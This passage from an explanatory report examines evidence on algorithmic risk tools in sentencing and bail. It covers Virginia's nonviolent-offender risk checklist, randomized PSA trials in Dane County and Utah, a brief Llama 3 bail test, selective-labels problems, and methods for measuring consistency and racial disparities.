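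If the total is below the cutoff, the officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet, just under the sentencing range. The alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail for a person facing more than 12 months in prison, and probation or another sentence outside custody for a person facing jail. The score is further back in the papers and only ranks defendants against each other, so the judge never learns whether "low risk" means a 5 percent chance of reconviction or a 25 percent chance.

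Judges can ignore the tick without explaining why. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only widens the range of sentences that count as inside them. A judge complies with the guidelines whether he sends a low-risk defendant to prison for the usual term or gives him probation.

### How accurate the scores are

Virginia's tool predicts only a little better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to their revised study, calculated an AUC of 0.579. This means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool ranks them correctly about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. They also built a model with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They gave it many more facts, including race, and its AUC was 0.591. The tool's predictions are therefore weak mainly because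 age, employment and criminal record don't contain much information about who will be convicted again, rather than because the checklist is simple.

Most other tools score higher than Virginia's. In a systematic review by Fazel and colleagues (2022), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, nine tools used at sentencing had AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. The larger studies in that review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, and Virginia's is near the bottom of that range. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

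Virginia's AUC is low partly because the people its tool ranks all committed similar low-level offences. A tool that covers everybody also ranks pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as a 70-year-old who has served 40 years for murder and a 19-year-old convicted over drugs, and these pairs raise its AUC. A court choosing a tool should ask for its AUC among the defendants the tool would score there.

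The tool was a weak predictor, but it did separate the people most likely to be reconvicted from those least likely. Among Virginians who received no custody, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest-scoring tenth. The tool also sorted people by risk on the borderline of a prison sentence, who matter more because a recommendation might keep them out of prison. Judges may not have learned anything new from the scores, since they could already see the defendant's age and record.

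AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. Most validation studies also measure reoffending by rearrests or reconvictions, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

### Did judges pay attention to the tick?

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Defendants a point or two apart on the checklist are much alike, and so are their cases, but the box is ticked only for those on one side of the cutoff. If sentences jump at the cutoff and nothing else does, the tick is the likely cause.

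Age, gender, recent convictions and the guideline sentence did not jump at the cutoff, which also suggests that officials were not lowering scores to get people under it. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. In the appendix, the difference is 1.75 months, on an average of about 11 months. The 95 percent range, based on the standard error, runs from about five days to just over three months, so judges clearly responded, but the size of the response is uncertain.

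Judges gave an alternative punishment to 44 percent of the people with a tick and 16 percent of those without one. The 44 percent overstates how much judges relied on the tick, because it includes people who would have received an alternative punishment anyway. The jump at the cutoff is a better measure of reliance, although it only covers borderline cases.

### Fewer people in prison, or different people?

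A jump at the cutoff doesn't mean that the tool reduced imprisonment. Judges might have become more lenient towards people with a tick and harsher towards people without one, and the prisons would be as full as before. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the two years before the launch with the two years after. They took the change among defendants who were eligible for a score and subtracted the change among those who were not:

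effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general move towards harsher sentencing. It gives the right answer if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the researchers found no sign that their trends differed before the launch. The figures below come from the appendix and are based on about 64,600 felony sentences. The ranges are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

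| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before the tool | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 points |
| Length of sentence | 9.3 months | +0.2 months | −0.2 to +0.6 months |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 points |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the ranges are narrow enough to rule out a large success. The legislature had hoped to divert a quarter of these offenders from custody. At the most favourable end of the range, the share sent to custody fell by less than one percentage point.

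The estimates suggest that reoffending rose slightly, by about one percentage point, and this increase became statistically significant when the researchers used six or eight years of data. One alternative measure in the working paper showed somewhat fewer new felony charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample had also become a little longer, so more time in custody could explain the drop. The 2024 version by Stevenson and Doleac concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

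If judges gave shorter sentences to people with a tick and the average sentence stayed the same, other people must have received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the lowest fifth. The Commission designed the tool only to recommend leniency, and an empty box was supposed to leave the ordinary guidelines in place, but judges seem to have treated it as a warning.

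In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offences that can only recommend harsher treatment. A high score raises the top of the sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score changes nothing. People just above the first cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. But overall, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after Virginia introduced the tool, and the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points.

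Several judges told the researchers that a judge may face public fury if she is lenient towards a man who then commits another rape, while no one notices if she imprisons a man unnecessarily. A low score, they said, gives her a second opinion to point to. This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The data do show that designers can't assume a tool meant to move sentences in one direction will only do that, and that evaluators have to count the people who got no recommendation as well as those who did.

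### Use of the tool over time

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It then shrank, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent in the years up to 2017. Judges may have responded at first because the tool was new and their training was recent, or they may have tried it and learned little from it.

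The share has since gone back up. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), 4,225 eligible offenders had a risk form in fiscal year 2025. The tool recommended an alternative for 49 percent of them, and judges gave one to 49.3 percent of that group, about 1,000 people.

This doesn't necessarily mean that judges have become more accepting of the tool, because the tool also changed. After a new study of reoffending, the Commission replaced the original checklist with one for drug offenders and another for larceny and fraud, and the revised forms no longer include employment or marriage. They recommend alternatives for about half of the people assessed, while the original was meant to do so for a quarter. In about a third of these cases, the alternative to prison was a jail term of less than 12 months.

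### The Tulane study

*AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, an article from Tulane University, describes a study of the same state. Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science, and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. They report that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

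The university's announcement does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If 40 in 100 drug offenders would have avoided incarceration without the tool, a rise of 16 percentage points would bring the number to 56, and a relative rise of 16 percent would bring it to about 46. Anyone using the figures in a budget or a brief would first need to know which is meant.

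Both studies found that the direct effect of a recommendation was to make judges more lenient, and that judges often declined to follow it. Both also found racial differences in how judges used their discretion, which a later section covers. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces total incarceration, whereas Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction.

A study that finds the tool kept more people out of custody and a study that finds no change can both be right. Suppose that 100 people are eligible and 40 of them have a tick on the checklist. Without the tool, judges would have spared 14 of those 40 and 16 of the other 60 from custody. With it, they spare 18 and 12. A study of the 40 would find that four more people avoided custody, while a study of all 100 would find that 30 were spared either way. A legislature that wants to save money on prisons needs the study of all 100,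 but the study of the 40 is more useful to a defence lawyer whose client has a tick. The studies may also cover different years and different versions of the checklist.

Ho's claim that following the tool reduces reoffending is harder to accept. Among people whom the tool recommended for an alternative to prison, he found that about 14 percent reoffended if the judge agreed and 25.71 percent if the judge imprisoned them instead. But judges didn't choose at random whom to imprison. If they picked out the people who were more dangerous, because of something in the file or in the courtroom, those people would have reoffended more whatever their sentence. The higher rate would then be evidence that the judges overrode the tool in the right cases.

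Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff is less open to this objection, because the people on either side were so alike, and it points the other way. People just above the cutoff, who went to jail more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The follow-up period began at sentencing, so time spent locked up explains some of that gap, and the researchers found no significant difference in new convictions. Still, the result does not support the idea that jail made these people more likely to offend.

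Outside researchers can test the competing explanations by running both comparisons on the same cases, because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* includes the eligibility factors, scoring factors and recommendation from each risk form.

### Why judges override the tool

Judges don't have to give a written reason for overriding the recommendation, so researchers have to infer their reasons from which defendants they did it for and from what judges told them in surveys and interviews.

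Youth has the clearest effect. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment, whether or not the tool had recommended it. The appendix shows that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter than those the same judge gave older people. As in the burglary case, youth counts as a sign of danger but also as a reason for mercy, because courts have long seen young people as more impulsive and less to blame.

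Legal theory has a standard way to combine what an offender deserves with the risk he poses. The most influential account of this kind, according to *Assessing Risk*, is Norval Morris's. He argued that what the offender deserves sets an upper limit on the punishment, and that the court may consider risk only below that limit. On this view, a judge who gives a high-risk young defendant a short sentence may have reached the limit. She has overridden the tool only if the sole aim of the sentence was the tool's aim of keeping the riskiest people in custody.

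Judges offset only part of the tool's effect on young defendants. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase in incarceration would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. A court that wants both a risk tool and leniency for the young should decide openly how to combine them, because otherwise each judge will decide alone.

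Women also received sentences about 12 percent shorter than their scores would suggest, and unemployed people received sentences about 7 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac see this as consistent with mercy too. Judges may worry about separating mothers from their children, or sympathize with someone who sold drugs because he had no job.

Judges may also depart from the score because they have information the tool lacks. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by checking whether judges departed in the direction of a better prediction, which came from their own machine-learning model. They found no sign of it. But their model, like the tool, used official records, so it left out facts such as a defendant's remorse, a place he had found in a treatment programme or the return of what he stole. The test suggests that judges weren't using the recorded facts better than the tool did, but it can't show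 whether they were making good use of unrecorded ones.

Some apparent overrides aren't really the judge's decision. About 90 percent of Virginia's guideline cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in a guilty plea, and the Commission lists a plea agreement first among the reasons judges give for sentencing above or below the guidelines. If the prosecutor and the defence have agreed on eight months in jail, the judge may approve the deal without giving the risk form's recommendation much thought. The form is available during the negotiations, so it may already have influenced the deal. About 30 percent of the people who seemed eligible in Stevenson and Doleac's data had no form, and Commission staff told the researchers that this was more common when the parties had already agreed on the sentence.

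A judge can't order treatment that the county doesn't offer. Research by Garrett and colleagues (cited in Stevenson and Doleac) suggests that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants where alternatives such as mental health treatment exist. Two University of Virginia studies, one on how the risk assessment tool works and one on judges' opinions of it, found that many low-risk people were not receiving alternatives such as substance abuse treatment (Associated Press, 2018, *Reports*). A state with this problem might divert more people by funding treatment places than by improving the score.

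Some judges don't trust the tool. In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered its results, and 38 percent said they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The tool's AUC of 0.579 gives judges some reason to doubt a single defendant's score, although their unaided predictions might be no better.

The overrides increased incarceration. In simulations in the appendix, incarceration of eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if judges had kept every low-risk person out of custody, and by about 7 points if those facing prison had instead spent 12 months in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that reoffending would have risen slightly. The reoffending estimate is shaky because of selective labels. The researchers had to assume that the people whom judges locked up would have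 reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges had good reasons for locking them up, reoffending would have risen more than estimated.

### Why officials in Catalonia rarely disagree

Virginia's judges declined more than half of the tool's recommendations. In Catalan prisons, as an earlier section described, officials disagreed with the RisCanvi risk rating only 3.2 percent of the time. These figures don't show that the Catalans deferred more to the computer, because one counts rejected recommendations and the other counts disagreements with a risk rating.

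The Catalan official confirms or changes a risk rating, so to disagree she has to believe she can predict better than the tool. The Virginia judge decides on a punishment, so she can accept the rating and still send the person to prison because the offence deserves it. If someone had asked her only whether the defendant was low-risk, she might have agreed with the tool nearly every time, as the Catalan officials did.

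Accountability could also help explain the difference between the two figures. An official who changes a rating from high to low overrides the system, and she may expect to be blamed if the prisoner commits a crime. In Virginia, ignoring the tick is often the cautious choice, because a defendant on probation can embarrass the judge by committing another crime. No one has tested this explanation by comparing the two systems directly.

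Virginia judges accept about half of the diversion recommendations, but they sentenced in line with the guidelines in 81.4 percent of all cases in fiscal year 2025, so they don't object to formulas in general. The difference may partly reflect the consequences of departing from the guidelines. Judges who do so must explain why in writing, and since 2009 the legislature has formally considered judges' compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. Ignoring a diversion recommendation requires no written explanation and doesn't count against their compliance. Familiarity may also explain some of the difference, because the guidelines for most nonviolent offenders were based on the time that similar people used to serve.

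### Results from other courts

Studies from other places are more encouraging on average, but most are weaker than the Virginia study. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools, covering pretrial detention as well as sentencing. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, the tools were associated with lower rates of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

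An odds ratio is the odds of an event with the tool divided by the odds without it. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a court would otherwise imprison 60 percent of defendants, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 0.63 gives 0.945, which means about 49 percent would be imprisoned. By the same method, a reoffending rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent.

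A drop from 60 to 49 percent would be a large success for any court, and it is far outside the range that Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia. Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Bias can arise because a court often buys a risk tool when it already wants to lock up fewer people. It may also train its judges and open treatment programmes in the same year, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the tool. Stevenson and Doleac guarded against this by using ineligible defendants in the same courts as a comparison group. The safest protection is to decide at random which cases come with a score, as researchers have done at bail hearings.

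## Testing whether the advice makes decisions better

Researchers gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score in randomly chosen bail cases. The judge agreed with the score more often in those cases but did not make significantly more accurate decisions. Other researchers have estimated by simulation that an algorithm could greatly reduce crime or jailing. Both findings concern bail, where the defendant's later conduct can at least partly test the decision. A sentence has no such test, so courts have to evaluate jail-time estimates indirectly.

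### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A bail judge wants to know what a defendant will do if she releases him. Researchers can later find out whether he came to court and did not reoffend, but only if she released him. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where "label" is the machine-learning term for the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict.

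A missing outcome can also look like a good one. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that defendants in jail always appear in court, but this doesn't show that they would have come if released. A model trained on the raw records could learn to predict that the people judges considered too risky to release would never miss a hearing.

Researchers can try to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming, as the Virginia simulations did, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. This works if judges decide only on recorded facts. But suppose two men have identical files and one tells the judge he plans to leave the state, so she jails him and releases the other. If researchers assign both men the same risk, they ignore what he told her. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* warns that every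 method of filling in these outcomes depends on assumptions that no one can verify.

### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants one year, and 160 of them, or 20 percent, reoffend. It then buys a risk score. The next year it releases 700 of 1,000, and 119 of them, or 17 percent, reoffend. The vendor can truthfully claim that the reoffending rate among released defendants fell by three percentage points.

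But the court also held 100 more people. The number of people who were released and stayed out of trouble fell from 640 to 581, and nobody knows how many of those in jail would have stayed out of trouble if released. The score also may not have caused the change. The Virginia study used a comparison group to account for other causes, but that works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers don't need that assumption if they choose at random which cases get the advice.

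### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and flags a high risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender.

Imai's (2024) slides, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the scoring rule for the new-crime score. Under this rule, the man in the fictional burglary case would get two points for being 22 and one for his earlier conviction. Those three points would put him at level 3 of 6 if he had no pending charge, missed court date or earlier term in custody.

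A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the main choice is between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires one. Some defendants pay cash bail and are released, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials or another court has asked the jail to hold them.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the PSA if a particular digit of the number was even. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it, so the PSA could affect their conduct only through the judge's decision. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these data interim and present the results to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final findings.

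| Decision and recommendation | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had the PSA. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, because two changes cancelled out. With the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail more often on people for whom the tool recommended it (52 percent, compared with 43 percent without the PSA) and less often on the others (11 percent, compared with 15 percent). An evaluator who looked only at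 the overall bail rate would have concluded that the PSA had no effect on the judge.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases in each group

To test whether these changes improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A *missed reoffender* is someone who gets a signature bond and then commits a new crime. *Unnecessary cash bail* is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Missed reoffenders are on record, but unnecessary cash bail can't be counted directly because no one observes what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem.

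Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each group. Without advice, the judge gives 700 people a signature bond, and 140 of them reoffend. With advice, she gives one to 680 people, and 130 of them reoffend. Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would not reoffend if given a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences.

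| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 700 | 680 | −20 |
| Signature bond, reoffended (missed) | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 560 | 550 | −10 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | *N* − 560 | *N* − 550 | +10 |
| Total errors | *N* − 420 | *N* − 420 | 0 |

If *N* is 750, unnecessary cash bail rises from 190 cases to 200. If *N* is 650, it rises from 90 to 100. The increase is 10 either way, because *N* cancels out in the subtraction. The trial can therefore measure how much the advice changes the judge's number of errors, but not the number itself. Here, she misses 10 fewer reoffenders and imposes unnecessary cash bail on 10 more people, so her total number of errors stays the same.

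The reoffending rate among released people, however, falls from 20 percent to 19.1 percent, which a vendor could call an improvement.

Whether the advice helped depends on how bad each type of error is. The harm falls by the equivalent of 5 missed reoffenders if unnecessary bail is half as bad as a missed reoffender, but rises by 10 if it is twice as bad. The trial can't determine these weights, so the court has to choose them and should do so before it sees the results.

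### What the trial found about accuracy

With new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in missed reoffenders, unnecessary cash bail or their total. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the same with missed court dates or violent crime as the outcome. Seeing the PSA's recommendation also did not make the judge's departures from it significantly more accurate.

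Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems right, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In the worked example, the estimated change in total error is zero, with a 95 percent range of about six percentage points either way. The Dane County groups were slightly smaller than 1,000, although the researchers adjusted for facts such as age and criminal record, which may have narrowed the range.

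A court planning its own trial should calculate beforehand how many cases it needs. With error rates like those in the example, it would need about 3,200 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point fall in total error. For a two-point fall, it would need about 20,000 in each group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where the PSA would help most. Their analysis favoured showing it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were relatively high and it also flagged a risk of violence. They estimated that this would reduce total error by only about one percentage point. This fits the experiments on selective advice described earlier, though the gain was much smaller.

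### The risk score and a language model on their own

A judge decided every case in the trial, but the researchers could still estimate how well the PSA's recommendations would have done on their own. When the recommendation matched the judge's decision, any error was the same for both, so the researchers only had to examine the cases where the two differed. They had outcomes for some of those cases.

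In the group without the PSA, for example, the judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. If a quarter of these people reoffended, as in the whole sample, following the PSA would have meant cash bail for the roughly 49 who reoffended and unnecessary cash bail for the other 146. In another 89 cases, the judge chose cash bail and the PSA would have recommended release. Nobody knows how many of those 89 people would have reoffended. Even if none would have, following the PSA would have led to 57 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made (146 minus 89).

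The total is less clear. In this example, the PSA makes between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge, depending on what the 89 people would have done. A difference as small as 8 could be due to chance.

The published results, which use both groups to narrow the range, show the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in missed reoffenders was generally not significant. The comparison clearly favoured the judge only if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed reoffender. Below that, it was inconclusive, and it did not favour the PSA at any weight the researchers tried. The evidence against the PSA was stronger for violent crime. In the earlier version of the paper, the comparison favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed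 violent offender.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the PSA uses, and asked it to decide whether to impose cash bail and explain why. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. It generally didn't differ significantly from the judge in how often it missed reoffenders.

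The judge had more information than either tool. A police affidavit described the arrest, and a defence lawyer could tell the court about the defendant's family or job. The Llama 3 result also comes from one prompt and a model available in 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models or a model that can read the whole file.

### A larger trial with harsher judges

The same tool had a different effect on bail in a trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests, again with the PSA provided at random. Judges made the first bail decision on paper, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. They released only about 18 percent of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA, and about 24 percent when they did.

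The Utah judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points, nearly the same as in Dane County. But the Dane County judge released as many people as before, while the Utah judges released more, because the PSA was usually more lenient than they were when they disagreed. A court can't use another court's results to predict how a tool will change its jail population unless it also knows whether its own judges are more or less lenient than the tool.

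Imai and colleagues don't give a single verdict on whether the Utah decisions improved. The more costly someone considers cash bail itself to be, the more the results favour giving judges the PSA. Their analysis also takes into account something that the Dane County method ignores, which is what happens if the judge does impose cash bail. They sort defendants into four types:

- those who would not reoffend either way;
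- those whom only cash bail would keep from reoffending;
- those who would reoffend only if they got cash bail, for instance because a spell in jail cost them their job;
- those who would reoffend either way.

The Dane County method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not stop him from reoffending. The Utah method can treat such cases differently, but it needs the stronger assumption that the researchers have all the information that influenced both the judges' decisions and the defendants' later conduct. This is plausible in Utah because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the police affidavits. It would be hard to defend for a sentencing hearing, where the judge sees and hears the defendant.

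### Why a simulation found large gains

The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which estimated cuts of up to 24.7 percent in crime or 41.9 percent in jailing, relied on differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the courts assigned cases to judges at random and that some judges were more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method of comparison "contraction".

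Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 miss court. A stricter judge, with 100 similar defendants, releases 80, and 15 miss court. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and has the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 8 of those 10 missed court, then 80 people remain free and 10 of them miss court, compared with the stricter judge's 15. The researcher knows all of these outcomes because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm chooses from.

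The 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the algorithm's results benefit from whatever she noticed about them in court. The researchers had no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the simulation under several assumptions about what those outcomes would have been.

The judges in the study released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to put too much weight on the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people arrested for something minor and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious charge.

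An algorithm can correct such mistakes if it makes the decisions, as the simulation assumes, or if judges follow it in the right cases. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but replacing every decision gave ambiguous results.

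### What accounts for the different conclusions

The results of this simulation and the Dane County trial differ partly because the simulation replaced judges with an algorithm, while the trial gave a judge advice. The Dane County judge already agreed with the PSA in about 70 percent of cases, and seeing it changed few decisions. Even an excellent algorithm would have had little effect on accuracy if the judge had responded to it in the same way.

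This can't explain why the PSA did worse than the judge when the researchers compared the two directly. But the algorithms differed. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on cases from the local courts and combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while the PSA uses the same simple point system everywhere.

The cutoff for recommending bail or jail matters at least as much as how well the tool ranks people. To test whether an algorithm ranks people better than judges do, a researcher can set it to jail as many people as the judges did and compare how much crime follows. In Dane County, among cases where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. A tool that recommends cash bail more often than judges impose it will lead to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants well.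 The trial tested the PSA's ranking together with the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations. If the formula was the problem, the county could improve the advice without a new algorithm. An evaluator should report both comparisons, one at the tool's actual cutoff and one at the judges' bail rate.

The judges may also have differed in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results, some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. The researchers then collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct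 particularly well.

Both groups of judges were using information that the algorithm lacked, but only one group was using it well. This explanation is tentative because the sample is small. Still, the finding shows how a tool could help half of a court's judges, harm the other half and appear to have no effect on average. In that case, the court might improve its results more by showing judges which of their overrides worked out than by replacing the tool. But it would have reliable feedback only on overrides that released someone, because it can't observe what detained people would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

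### Why sentencing is harder to test

In the worked example, whether a decision is an error depends on whether the defendant would reoffend on a signature bond. There is no equivalent fact for the length of a sentence. If the burglar gets 24 months and commits another burglary after his release, this doesn't prove that he deserved 36. If he never offends again, 12 months might have been enough, or he might have deserved 24 anyway.

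The selective labels problem is also worse in sentencing than in bail decisions. A bail judge in Dane County mostly chose between two options, while a sentencing judge in the burglary case can choose any number of months from 12 to 60. Researchers see only what happened after the term she chose.

A court can still run a randomised trial to learn how much a jail-time estimate changes sentences. But if it assigned the estimate case by case, as in Dane County, a judge who saw estimates in half of her burglary cases would learn what burglars usually get and remember it in the other half. That would make the two groups of sentences more alike, and the trial would understate the effect. The court could instead draw lots for the order in which judges get the tool and compare those who have it with those still waiting. This needs many judges, because with only ten, one unusually harsh judge could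 distort the result.

### What a court can measure instead

A court can measure whether the advice makes judges more *consistent*. If it assigns cases at random, each judge should get a similar mix, so large differences in their average sentences come mainly from the judges. Suppose three judges average 20, 30 and 40 months for burglary without the tool, and 26, 30 and 34 with it. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges has shrunk from 20 months to 8.

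However, comparing judges' average sentences misses some inconsistency. Two judges can both average 30 months if one is harsh with young offenders and lenient with older ones and the other does the opposite. The court can detect this by having several judges sentence the same written files, though the judges won't see the defendants. Neither method can show that the sentences are right. Judges who gave every burglar 36 months would be perfectly consistent, even though they ignored relevant differences such as whether the burglar had returned the jewellery.

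*Reversals on appeal* are useful because another court has reviewed the decision. But appeal courts often uphold sentences that are lawful but longer than they should be. They also review only the cases that someone appeals, which is another form of selective labels. Defendants appeal mainly when they think a sentence is too long, so a tool that shortened sentences might reduce reversals without improving the reasoning behind any of the sentences. Reversals may also be too rare for a small trial. If appeal courts reversed 2 percent of sentences and the tool halved that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

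*Reoffending* matters to the public, but it doesn't measure whether the punishment was deserved, and police and court records don't include unreported crime. The result also depends on when the count starts. If it runs for three years from the sentencing date, a man who serves 24 months has one year in the community when he could reoffend, while a man who serves 36 has none. A tool that made sentences longer would therefore seem to reduce reoffending, even if it made people more dangerous after release. Counting from the release date avoids this problem but leaves out any crime prevented while the person was in prison, so an evaluator should report both counts.

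*Time in custody* is the easiest outcome to measure, and it captures much of the burden on defendants and the expense to taxpayers. The evaluator should count both months imposed and months served for every eligible defendant. This measure doesn't show whether the time served a purpose, so a tool that halved every sentence would score very well.

A tool may improve one of these measures and make another worse, so the court should decide in advance which results would count as success. Suppose the estimates cut the average time in custody by two months and raise three-year reoffending by one percentage point. In a court that sentences 1,000 people a year, that is a total of about 167 fewer years in custody and 10 more people who reoffend. A judge mainly concerned with protecting the public might reject the tool, while one who thinks the old sentences were longer than people deserved might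 keep it.

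## Checking for unequal effects on defendants

A court that uses AI advice can treat one group of defendants more harshly than another for three reasons. The past decisions the advice is based on may have been unequal, the tool may make more mistakes about one group, or judges may respond to the same advice differently depending on who the defendant is. Most of the research is about race in the United States, but the same checks work for sex, age or nationality.

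### Unequal sentences in the data

Suppose a court has given burglars from group A an average of 30 months and burglars from group B an average of 24, although their cases don't differ in any way that should affect the sentence. If a model predicts these averages, its vendor can truthfully say that it matches past sentences closely. But a defence lawyer who relies on it will expect a client from group A to get six months more than a similar client from group B. Testing the model against past sentences can't expose this problem, because a model without the gap would score worse.

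Stevenson and Doleac compared Virginia defendants who had the same risk score, the same recommended guideline sentence and the same judge, and found that Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer. The gap barely changed when they also accounted for a prediction of reoffending that used race, so differences in predicted risk don't seem to explain it. Facts missing from the records might explain some of it. Whatever the cause, a jail-time model trained on these sentences could learn the gap.

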